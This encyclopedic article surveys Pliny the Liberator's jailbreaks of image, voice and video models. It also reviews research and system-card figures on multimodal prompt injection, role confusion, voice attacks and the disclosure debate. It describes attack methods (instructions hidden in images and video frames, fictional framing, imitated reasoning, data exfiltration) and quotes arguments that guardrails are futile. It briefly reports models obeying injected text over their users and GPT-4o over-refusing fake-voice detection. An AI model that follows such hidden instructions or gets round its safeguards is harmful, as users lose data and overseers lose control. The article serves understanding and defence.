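# Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks of image, voice and video models

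## Who Pliny is and what a multimodal jailbreak is

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an AI red teamer, someone who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Since 2023 Pliny has published jailbreaks for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, often within hours of a model's release. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained or set it to refuse, such as a drug recipe or a picture of a celebrity in a scene the company's rules forbid. Most jailbreaks are typed text, but some of Pliny's involve images, audio or video. These kinds of input and output, along with text, are called modalities, and a multimodal model takes in or produces more than one of them.

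OpenAI announced GPT-4o, one such model, at about 10:30 am Pacific time on Monday 13 May 2024, and showed it holding spoken conversations and working with uploaded audio and video as well as text. At 2:29 pm, Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X (VentureBeat, 2024). The jailbreak was a text prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. It got the model to write explicit song lyrics and to attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray, both of which it otherwise declined to do.

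Pliny, who then posted as "Pliny the Prompter", gave VentureBeat an interview by direct message. They wrote that they had never jailbroken anything before language models and had started about nine months earlier. That would be the summer of 2023, which doesn't quite fit VentureBeat's date of May 2023 for the founding of BASI PROMPT1NG, Pliny's community on the chat platform Discord. Pliny said the community began as a handful of Twitter friends who set one another puzzles, such as getting a customised ChatGPT to reveal its hidden instructions. Its stated aims were to teach jailbreaking and to advance red teaming.

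The Discord had 40,000 members by December 2025, according to the notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. Pliny appeared on the episode with a disguised voice, alongside a collaborator called John V. The notes also introduce BT6, a group of 28 hackers who vet new members for skill and integrity and turn down work if they can't release the resulting data openly. BT6's promotional site, *Frontier AI Red Team*, names Pliny as the group's leader and lists multimodal exploits among the techniques the group claims to have pioneered.

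Pliny began to post jailbreaks routinely on the day a model launched. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, two models that anyone can download and run, and Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" them, listing outputs on illegal drugs, a firebomb, a nerve agent and malware. OpenAI had tested the models and found them about as resistant to jailbreaks as its earlier o4-mini. It was also offering $500,000 in a red teaming challenge for people who reported new risks. Pliny posted on X instead, and Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) contrasts this with a private submission to the company. In June 2026 Pliny made a similar announcement about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and this time the company disputed it in detail.

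### Safety training, filters and system prompts

What a jailbreak has beaten depends on where the company put the prohibition.

Safety training adjusts a model's own parameters so that it is likely to refuse certain requests, such as a question about making a nerve agent. It does not reliably erase what the model has learned about chemistry. A typical jailbreak rephrases or reframes the request until the model is no longer likely to refuse and instead answers using what it has learned.

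A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Coaxing the model doesn't affect the filter, which checks the text or picture independently. Pliny's experience fits this. Asked in 2024 which systems were hardest to break, they named, among others, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot, whose filtering wiped the whole conversation. GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku were among the easiest.

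A system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to a model, normally not shown to the user. It can tell the model to avoid a topic or keep to a certain tone. The model reads it as text like any other, and it affects the model's behaviour because training has taught the model to give it weight. Whoever writes the system prompt can also use it to loosen that behaviour.

OpenAI lets users build and share custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with standing instructions written by the user. On 29 May 2024, Pliny published one called "GODMODE GPT" with a jailbreak already built in, so visitors needed no skill to use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), it swore freely and gave instructions for making napalm and methamphetamine. OpenAI removed it within hours and told the news site Futurism that it had done so over "a violation of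 our policies".

Taking down a custom GPT removes one copy of a jailbreak but doesn't make the model resist it, and accounts differ on how well OpenAI fixed the model itself. VentureBeat wrote that the company patched the launch-day prompt for GPT-4o. Pliny told the same outlet that, to their knowledge, none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. Pliny said people sometimes reported that a prompt had stopped working, but a few retries or a couple of changed words brought it back. Both accounts could be right, because a company can quickly block a particular wording and still leave the weakness it exploited. Pliny also said that providers had sent them a "fair share of warnings" but had never banned them. Pliny made these claims in 2024, and no provider confirmed them in the interview.

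The Fable 5 dispute involved the same layers. Anthropic runs that model behind classifiers, which are filters that sort requests and replies by risk. In sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, the system switches to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Pliny claimed to have got round the restrictions by coordinating several AI agents, and posted screenshots and an alleged system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the posts showed someone coaxing the model past its conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that the classifiers were still working.

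Part of this disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. In the ordinary sense, it is any input that gets a model to produce what its maker set it to refuse. Anthropic reserved the term for attacks that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. A person can therefore coax Fable 5 past a refusal without jailbreaking it by Anthropic's definition.

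### Two meanings of "multimodal jailbreak"

People use the phrase "multimodal jailbreak" in two ways, and neither describes the GPT-4o prompt of 13 May. The model was multimodal, but the jailbreak was typed and the output was text. Even in the X-ray case, the picture was only the subject of the user's question.

In one sense of "multimodal jailbreak", the forbidden instructions enter through an image, a sound or a video. Two of Pliny's favourite tricks in 2024 were hiding instructions in an image and putting text in a single frame of a video. The reply can be ordinary text. The company may have guarded these inputs less well than typed ones. A filter that reads only typed messages will miss words inside a picture, and a model whose safety training consisted mostly of typed requests may not treat the same request as forbidden when it comes as pixels or speech.

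This route also allows attacks on other people. A user who uploads a doctored picture to get around a model's rules is jailbreaking it. If a stranger plants instructions in a picture or web page that someone else's model later processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator, that is prompt injection. The technique may be identical, but the user is the victim of a prompt injection.

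In the other use, the model produces forbidden content as an image, a sound or a video. Pliny's examples include an explicit song from ChatGPT's voice mode and a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora 2. The input may be just a typed sentence, and the output is often objectionable in itself, as with a real person's likeness, rather than for any information it contains. Checking the typed request can fail because an innocent description may still produce a forbidden picture. The company then has to inspect the output itself, including every second of a video.

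The two call for different defences. A company needs a model or filter that checks words in a picture as strictly as words in a message to stop hidden instructions, and one that can assess a finished song or clip to stop forbidden output. A single attack can do both, using a doctored image to produce a forbidden one, but success at one is poor evidence about the other. For example, getting a video generator to draw a protected character doesn't show whether a chatbot will follow text hidden in a photograph.

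### The argument over publishing

Pliny gave VentureBeat several reasons for jailbreaking models. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," they said, and they described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over the researchers and money on the other side. They also called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and argued that the public ought to know what current models can really do. In their view, the restrictions also block harmless uses such as humour, songs and medical or financial analysis, and finding holes in public helps the companies by exposing vulnerabilities before they get out of hand. More speculatively, Pliny said that taking the "chains" off AI would make a future conflict between humans and sentient machines less likely.

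The Latent Space notes call guardrails "security theater" that makes models less capable and no safer, because openly available models are close behind the closed ones and anyone refused by one model can turn to another. On this view, real safety work happens in the physical world and in the wider systems around a model. The same commitment to openness led Pliny to sit out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic for breaking its defences, because they wanted the contest data released. They also complained of interface bugs, faulty judging and shifting goals.

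Outside observers partly support Pliny's claim that guardrails are "fruitless". The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) describes the guardrails on many systems as "more like suggestions than barriers". The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that its testers had broken every leading model they tried, as Pliny would predict. But getting help with biological misuse took them about five hours, against ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. More capable models were not much harder to break, so Davies credits the improvement to the engineering that companies put into defence. "Fruitless" seems too strong, because needing seven hours of expert work would stop many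 people, though not a determined specialist.

Those hours are also relevant to the main objection to Pliny's practice of posting jailbreaks. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break protects against people with less skill or patience only until the expert posts a working method, which anyone can then copy in seconds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe because people who mean harm could use it before the company fixes the flaw. They cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

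Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise the companies, reporting that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. For the most dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, that route is a bounty programme with a strict non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades each finding against criteria it does not publish. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. A researcher who will not accept permanent silence has few outlets other than X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer the older custom in computer security, in which the finder gives the company a few months to fix the flaw before publishing it.

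In July 2026 Pliny moved towards that custom when they claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method for a disclosure period. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported that the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak and kept the restriction until 30 June. We can only guess whether this influenced Pliny. We can also only guess what kind of method it was, because "universal" has no fixed meaning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use it for a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request, while the Latent Space notes use it for one that works across models and modalities. Nothing public shows that the withheld method was multimodal.

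### What a post can establish

Most of Pliny's demonstrations are known only from Pliny's own posts. A genuine screenshot or clip shows that a model produced the output at least once, but not how many attempts failed first. Pliny's remark about needing "a few retries" to revive an old prompt suggests that there are often some failures. Song and video generators can return something different each time they run, so a striking clip could have come on the first attempt or after many.

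It can be unclear whether a jailbreak worked even once. Anthropic examined the Fable 5 screenshots and told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. The automatic switch to Opus 4.8 could explain this, though Anthropic did not say so. It said the genuine outputs contained only general information already available in public sources. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, as Pliny does in the opposite one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), however, treated the bypass as fact.

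Researchers measure how often an attack works by running it many times against a fixed set of forbidden requests. They report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce forbidden output. Some companies publish comparable figures in a system card, a developer's report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Pliny's posts don't include such figures, but they can be the first public sign of a weakness, sometimes on the afternoon of the model's launch.

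## Instructions hidden in images and video frames

Pliny said in a 2024 interview with VentureBeat that they had hidden instructions in an image file and given it to ChatGPT. They had also hidden text in one frame of a video, which they called "multimodal subliminal messaging". The interview is still the main record of both techniques, but it covers them in one sentence. Pliny gave no dates, did not name the model that read the video, and did not say how either model responded.

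Both demonstrations took place between the summer of 2023, when Pliny took up jailbreaking, and the interview. The video model was plausibly Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, since people outside Google were testing its video processing by February 2024. That month, Vumetric's *New Image/Video Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) included a warning from the security writer Bruce Schneier that attacks through video would follow. The timing shows only that a suitable model existed. Pliny's description of the image attack is too short to settle whether ChatGPT read words in the picture itself or got them from the file by some other route.

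Other people left better records of similar attacks. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to read images in autumn 2023, with GPT-4V. By 14 October, Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, had collected several pictures that took control of the model. One, from Meet Patel, contained plainly visible text, which GPT-4V obeyed instead of describing the picture as the user had asked. Riley Goodside's picture looked like a blank white square, but the model responded by advertising a sale at a cosmetics chain. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, made a cartoon that got GPT-4V to send a summary of the user's earlier conversation to a server he controlled. Daniel Feldman hid instructions in an image of a CV and, in words close to Pliny's, called the trick "subliminal messaging but for computers". The Decoder reported that Feldman told readers it didn't always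 work.

Rehberger also produced the clearest video case. In the Embrace The Red post *Google AI Studio*, from August 2024, he showed that text in a video's frames could make Gemini leak a user's data. His demonstration came after Pliny's interview and doesn't confirm Pliny's result, but it makes the claim easy to believe.

### How a model takes in a picture

A language model first turns each word of a typed message, or each piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A picture has to become vectors too, and *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, converts the image into vectors that represent what is in it. A connector then translates those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the vectors from the typed text and writes its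 reply.

The vectors can carry the meaning of any writing in the picture. Developers want this because people photograph menus, receipts and error messages and ask about them. When Willison uploaded a photo of a giant pumpkin on a scale, GPT-4V read its weight from the display. The same ability lets a model read instructions in a photo.

Models generally process video as a series of still frames, so they process text in one frame much as they would text in an image. At 30 frames a second, a viewer has a thirtieth of a second to notice it.

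An attack through the encoder doesn't need words. Researchers at Florida International University changed the pixels of ordinary pictures, such as one of a panda, by amounts too small for a person to see, and the changes caused some models to bypass their safeguards. Software that looks for writing in pictures would not detect these changes. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reported that the small models many businesses use for routine work were particularly susceptible.

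### Why safeguards miss the instructions

OpenAI already knew when it released GPT-4V that filters for typed text would miss words in a picture, and its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) discussed such attacks. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, the company wrote that putting the information in an image "makes it infeasible to use text-based" rules of thumb to catch it. A company can run software that reads the text in each picture and passes it to the filter. Gong and colleagues tried that and two other defences on open models, but none worked once the researchers adapted their attack.

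Safety training based mostly on typed requests may leave a similar gap. When Gong and colleagues put test questions in pictures, they got forbidden answers to 82.5% of them on average across six open models, compared with 44.8% when the questions were typed. They attributed the difference to weak safety alignment of visual input.

Their data partly support that explanation. One of the six models, CogVLM, gave few forbidden answers to typed questions mainly because it kept replying that there was no information in the image, which isn't really a refusal. Without CogVLM the averages are about 82% and 52%, a smaller but still large gap. The researchers also typed out the attack's full wording to test whether the wording alone explained the results. On a smaller set of 50 questions, this got forbidden answers from two of the other models 60% and 30% of the time, compared with 92% and 90% when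 part of the wording was in a picture. The wording clearly helped, but the picture added a lot. All six are older open models, and several already had weak safeguards against typed requests.

Better refusals would not have stopped most of the attacks in the pictures Willison collected. A model that refused every dangerous request could still advertise a sale, because that isn't forbidden content. The model failed because it obeyed words it was supposed to describe. Willison attributed this to gullibility. Language models are useful because they follow instructions, and he knew of no reliable way to make them follow only the right ones.

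### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested a more precise version of this idea. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous stream, with tags marking each stretch as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, the model's reply, or material from a tool such as a web browser. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each stretch has. Ye and colleagues suspected that models instead judge that authority by how the text sounds.

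To find out, they built probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model has given to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags and not the style of the writing. Then they applied the probes to an ordinary conversation about gardening and found that the tags made almost no difference. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% on average for being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's.

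This matters because anyone can imitate a style. Ye and colleagues added text that sounded like a model's own reasoning to a set of forbidden requests and tried them on six OpenAI models. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the imitated reasoning, the requests succeeded 60% of the time on average. Absurd reasoning worked about as well as plausible reasoning, but when the researchers reworded it to keep the argument and remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data through more ordinary prompt injections. These succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% of the time in the group where they measured the most.

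These tests used text. Since a picture's vectors join the same stream, words in a picture might well gain authority in the same way. But a model might pick up less of a sentence's style from a picture, or might have learned to treat whatever comes from the encoder as something to describe. Role confusion could explain why GPT-4V followed the instruction in the blank square, but so could the simpler view that it followed any instruction it could read.

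### Ranking instructions and limiting damage

OpenAI handles competing instructions mainly by training its models to rank them by who gave them, a method called the instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system messages outrank messages from developers who build products on the model, and developers' messages outrank users'. OpenAI also trains its models to ignore instructions in web pages or in connectors, which are links to outside services such as email.

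The first OpenAI model with this training was GPT-4o mini, in July 2024. Pliny soon used a typed message to get it to ignore a system prompt to translate English into French and instead write what they asked for in English. Willison, who recorded the example, concluded that the technique was "clearly not quite there yet". The example involved no picture, but it shows that the hierarchy could fail even in the easiest setting, where the lower-ranked instruction came openly in the user's message. A year later OpenAI found that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main GPT-5 models, had got worse at following the hierarchy, and promised a fix.

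Pictures make the ranking harder to apply. An uploaded photo arrives as part of the user's message, so ranking by sender doesn't separate the user's question from a stranger's words in the photo. A company can decide that words in pictures have no authority, but the model still has to track which words came from the picture. If Ye and colleagues are right about how models assign roles, models do this kind of tracking badly.

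Companies can also accept that a model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and limit the harm that results. After Rehberger's demonstration, Google stopped AI Studio from loading the outside images that had carried the data away, according to Embrace The Red. Google's official security channel had given him no date for a fix, so he wrote to a Google employee on X, and the company fixed the leak within 24 hours. Gemini may have continued to follow text in video frames, but it could no longer leak data through those images.

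A year later, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) that a harmless-looking image could make Google's command-line version of Gemini leak a user's data. Permissions mattered again, because the default in that setup let the tool act through a connected service without asking the user. A request for confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the leak.

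### What the system cards measure

Recent models usually respond safely when a forbidden request comes with a picture. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of seven models, from GPT-5.1 to the three versions of GPT-5.6, on combinations of text and image that ask for hateful, extremist, self-harm or erotic content. OpenAI says the models avoided unsafe output between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, and that the small declines in GPT-5.6 were not statistically significant.

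Some of the improvement seems to have come earlier. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a compilation of benchmark results, lists GPT-4o at 94.6% for requests for illicit content with an image, and two GPT-5 models at 98.6% and 98.8%. That would be roughly three quarters fewer failures. The GPT-5.6 results have no score for this category, although it is the closest to the drug recipes and malware that Pliny likes to extract.

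It is hard to tell from these figures whether images are still a weaker point than typed text. OpenAI's main typed test is a separate set of conversations, deliberately built from cases that earlier models handled badly, so lower scores on parts of it than on the image test don't mean that images are now safer than text. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, would break its rules in everyday use, but the forecast covered only text conversations.

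A good refusal score is also weak evidence that a model will resist hidden instructions. Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers* reports that GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit instructions in OpenAI's 2023 tests. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published its system card, Willison had collected pictures containing instructions that the model obeyed.

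Resistance to prompt injection has to be tested separately, and it has improved much more. When attackers placed instructions in material from connectors, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every time, to the precision OpenAI reports. On a harder set involving web search and calls to other software, the score rose from 42.3% to 91.0%. However, these tests use known attacks, and none is specifically about pictures. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human red teamers reached success rates close to 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores, because people change their approach when an attack fails.

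Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and summarised by VentureBeat, come closer to measuring attacks through images. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Such an agent works largely from screenshots, so it receives much of what it reads as images. That may partly explain why it did so much worse, but the two settings also differed in other ways, including how much the agent was free to do.

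In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 along with its *System Card* (2026). The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The February test was different, so the fall from 78.6% to zero doesn't fairly measure the change. Still, the results suggest that the companies have made prompt injection much harder on their newest models, and some of that protection probably extends to text in pictures.

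It had not reached every product. In the same month, Sood (2026) reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that security researchers had used an innocent-looking image to make AI coding assistants expose sensitive data. This was about two years after Pliny told VentureBeat about their own hidden prompt.

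## ChatGPT's voice mode

Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that models with limited input, "like voice-only", were among the hardest to jailbreak. Typed jailbreaks, including the one Pliny posted on GPT-4o's launch day, often rely on symbols and formatting that are lost when the text is read aloud. Pliny still got a striking result from ChatGPT's voice mode a few months after the interview.

OpenAI had released that voice slowly. It demonstrated the feature in May 2024, when the voice could already sing, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024). In June the company delayed the launch to work on safety, and in July it gave access to a small group of subscribers. On 24 September it began releasing the feature, now called Advanced Voice Mode, to everyone on its Plus and Team plans. Bloomberg's *OpenAI rolls out new voice assistant to all paid ChatGPT users* (2024)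 reported that OpenAI said the voice could not impersonate other people and that new filters would catch some requests for music or copyrighted audio.

### The September 2024 clip

On 27 September, Pliny posted a video of Maple, one of five voices OpenAI had just added, rapping "WAP", a sexually explicit hit by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion. Pliny wrote that this required ChatGPT to sing, swear, moan, make sound effects, impersonate a public figure, produce copyrighted lyrics and "race-swap". The "race-swap" referred to the voice taking on an accent meant to sound African American, which Futurism (2024) called crude and uncomfortable. The public figure was presumably Nicki Minaj, since Pliny described the performance as in her style. Futurism took this to be a mistake about who recorded the song.

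Futurism thought Pliny had probably used clever prompting but could not establish the exact method, and wrote to Pliny to ask. Without knowing the method, nobody else can tell how much of the performance Pliny coached. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the performance, and Futurism's article includes no comment from the company.

Two days before the clip, Pliny posted what they said was Advanced Voice Mode's system prompt, which they had got the voice to recite. King of Computer Media's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode system prompt allegedly leaked* (2024) lists its rules: the model must not sing or hum, must not imitate a public figure's voice even on request, and must say it doesn't know who is speaking in a recording. Pliny warned that the model might have made some of this up or left parts out, but said they had checked the text in several new conversations. Repeated matches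 make it unlikely that the model invented all of it. The rule on singing also fits OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, which disclosed that the company had instructed the July test version not to sing at all.

An instruction is a weak way to stop a model from doing something it can do well, and one user soon got ChatGPT to sing anyway, without any special skill in jailbreaking. AJ Smith, an AI architect at S&P Global, posted a video of himself singing the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby" with ChatGPT. Smith told Ars Technica, in remarks that Futurism repeats, that a playful pretext was enough and that the voice gradually began to sing along. The duet also got past whatever remained of OpenAI's filters against musical output. The singing in Pliny's clip therefore looks less remarkable than the rest of it.

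### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT voice mode as a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model received and produced only text, so a text filter could check all of its input and output.

Advanced Voice Mode uses a single model that takes in and produces sound. Its replies have a tone, an accent and sometimes a melody, and listeners may recognise the voice as a particular person's, but none of this appears in a transcript. The lyrics of "WAP" are transcribed the same way whether the voice recites them flatly or raps them in imitation of a celebrity, and a moan may contain no words to transcribe.

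During OpenAI's testing, the model suddenly shouted "No!" and continued in a voice that resembled the tester's. A filter that checked only the transcript would have missed the change of voice.

OpenAI responded with a classifier that monitors the model's speech and cuts it off if the voice is not the preset one the user chose. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 5% of the deviations it flagged were false positives, and OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes ended harmless conversations, particularly in languages other than English.

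That classifier may have done little to stop Pliny's clip, because it checks whose voice is speaking, and Maple doing an impression may still register as Maple. OpenAI's checks for erotic and violent speech had a different gap. They looked for such language in a transcript of the user's request, so a user who could get an explicit song without asking in explicit terms would pass. OpenAI also checked transcripts of the replies, but blocked only certain high-severity categories, and a chart hit may not have fallen into one. The company knew that the model could make other troubling sounds. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Can Finish Thoughts, Imitate Voices Without Permission* mentions erotic moans, violent screams and gunshots. Pliny's method is unknown, so we can't say which of these gaps it used, if any.

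### Refusing aloud

For ordinary forbidden requests, speech seems to have been about as safe as text. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored transcripts of the replies. The model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in speech. It did not refuse harmless requests 89% of the time in text and 91% in speech. Safety training in text carried over to speech much better than it did to pictures in the older open models that Gong and colleagues tested.

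These were clean recordings of requests, though, not attempts to trick the model. OpenAI cautioned that intonation, background noise and people talking over one another could change the results. Its testers, more than 100 outside red teamers speaking a total of 45 languages, had seen signs that poor audio, echoes and interruptions made the model's safeguards less reliable. OpenAI described this evidence as anecdotal and didn't say how often the safeguards failed.

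The best-known measurement of voice jailbreaks is older. For *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024), Shen, Wu and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security tested the ChatGPT phone app in May 2024. They chose five questions on each of six forbidden subjects: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. They played synthetic speech to the phone and judged by hand whether each reply answered the question. Over ten days they held about 1,000 conversations.

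The app answered 23.3% of the questions when asked directly. It answered none about illegal activity or privacy, but 40% of those about hate speech, physical harm and pornography. The results were the same with a male, a female and a neutral voice.

The researchers then read aloud five typed jailbreaks that had worked well on earlier models. The success rate fell to 3.3%, which supports Pliny's view that voice was a difficult target. The jailbreaks took almost three minutes to speak on average, and the app sometimes mistook a pause for the end of the message and replied before the researchers reached the question. It also refused most of the jailbreaks even when the attached question was simple arithmetic, so some safeguard was probably detecting the jailbreaks themselves.

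Short requests with a fictional framing did far better, succeeding 77.8% of the time on average, from 46.7% for pornography to 93.3% for fraud. They took about eight seconds to say, and one of the three framings worked equally well in Chinese. Shen and colleagues emphasise the jump from 3.3% to 77.8%, but the 3.3% comes from jailbreaks that did worse than direct questions, which succeeded 23.3% of the time. The rise from 23.3% gives a better idea of what the fiction added. The differences between subjects are imprecise because each had only five questions.

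The study is almost certainly wrong to attribute these results to GPT-4o's new ability to process speech directly. Two days after the launch, Willison's *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (2024) explained that the app still used the old chain of three models. OpenAI had released GPT-4o's text and image input but not its audio, and on 16 May it added a notice to the iPhone app that a new voice mode was coming. The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* also concluded that the researchers had probably tested the existing voice feature. If GPT-4o wrote the replies, it would have been working from a transcript.

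Shen and colleagues therefore mostly measured how well a text model's safeguards held up when users spoke to it. A typed version of the same fiction might have worked just as well. Another early study, *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024), compared typed and spoken jailbreaks in a small test with the app and found the spoken ones slightly less successful. One attack got answers about illegal activity every time when typed and 80% of the time when spoken. We can't learn much from either study about the system that rapped for Pliny four months later.

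### Newer speech models

Researchers from Stanford University, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hitachi America later ran the CISPA team's attacks on models that process sound directly. In their benchmark, *AHELM* (2025), three GPT-4o audio models from late 2024 refused 96.7% to 99.4% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite only 25%, so the attacks still worked on other models.

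The benchmark also included systems that chained a transcription model to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. These refused about 98% or 99% of the time. They resemble the system that Shen and colleagues had easily broken in May, so the text model probably accounts for much of the improvement. *AHELM* suggested that OpenAI might have patched this weakness after the CISPA study, whose researchers had told the company about it before publishing.

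OpenAI's speech models did less well against other attacks. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that a spoken attack on GPT-4o Realtime succeeded 58% and 67% of the time on two sets of forbidden requests, compared with 44% and 40% for a text version. This is better evidence than the CISPA study provides that speech itself can make a model more vulnerable.

A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing too much. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) describes tests of whether the model could tell if recordings of speech, singing or background scenes were fake. It refused nearly every time, and its accuracy ranged from zero to 1.57%. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it to refuse these requests, although detecting fake voices can help protect people from impersonation.

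ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026 (Willison, *Introducing GPT-Live*). That model probably lacked much of the safety work that OpenAI had since put into its text models. Its replacement, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to a text model, initially GPT-5.5. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) suggest that the old system had fallen well behind on safety. The table gives the share of replies that OpenAI judged safe, first for requests from real users and then for synthetic requests designed to be difficult.

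| Subject | Advanced Voice Mode, real requests | GPT-Live-1, real requests | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic requests | GPT-Live-1, synthetic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Personal data | 96% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
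| Hate | not tested | not tested | 87% | 100% |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 61% | 97% |

The score for illicit behaviour improved greatly on both sets, and the fall in the score for emotional reliance was not statistically significant. But OpenAI chose the real requests from cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly, and aimed the synthetic ones at its weak areas. Almost any different model would look better on such a test, so the figures probably exaggerate the improvement. They also don't measure how either system behaves in everyday use.

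OpenAI has also changed the safeguards around the model, which now check both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can steer the reply, interrupt it with a spoken safety message or end the call. At the end of July, OpenAI added a watermark to GPT-Live's audio so that people can check where a recording came from. The watermark could help expose a clip passed off as a real singer, though it wouldn't stop the voice from performing a forbidden song.

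It is still difficult to tell how GPT-Live would respond to an attempt like Pliny's. The system card has no scores for singing, copyrighted lyrics, accents or impersonation. Red teamers did test impersonation with the surrounding filters switched off. OpenAI reports that the model followed its policy on this without extra work, but gives no success rate. For the requests from real users, OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating a reply and does not make clear how much of the speaker's tone reached the model.

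Transcripts may also be less reliable when both sides can talk at once. OpenAI warns on its help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, that the transcript in a user's chat history may not match what either side said, especially when speech overlaps. If OpenAI's safety checks depend on similar transcripts, they could miss some of the words as well as the tone. According to the same page, OpenAI still offers Advanced Voice Mode, and subscribers have to use it to share video or their screen during a conversation.

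## Image and video generators

Members of Pliny's Discord shared pictures of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol that got past the limits on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. VentureBeat raised them with Pliny in the 2024 interview and noted that they weren't obscene, but OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL-E models from drawing any public figure. The article's introduction lists similar images among the results of Pliny's own jailbreaks, but the interviewer credited the ones on the Discord to its members. Other people had separately made deepfakes of Swift with Microsoft Designer, which also ran on DALL-E 3.

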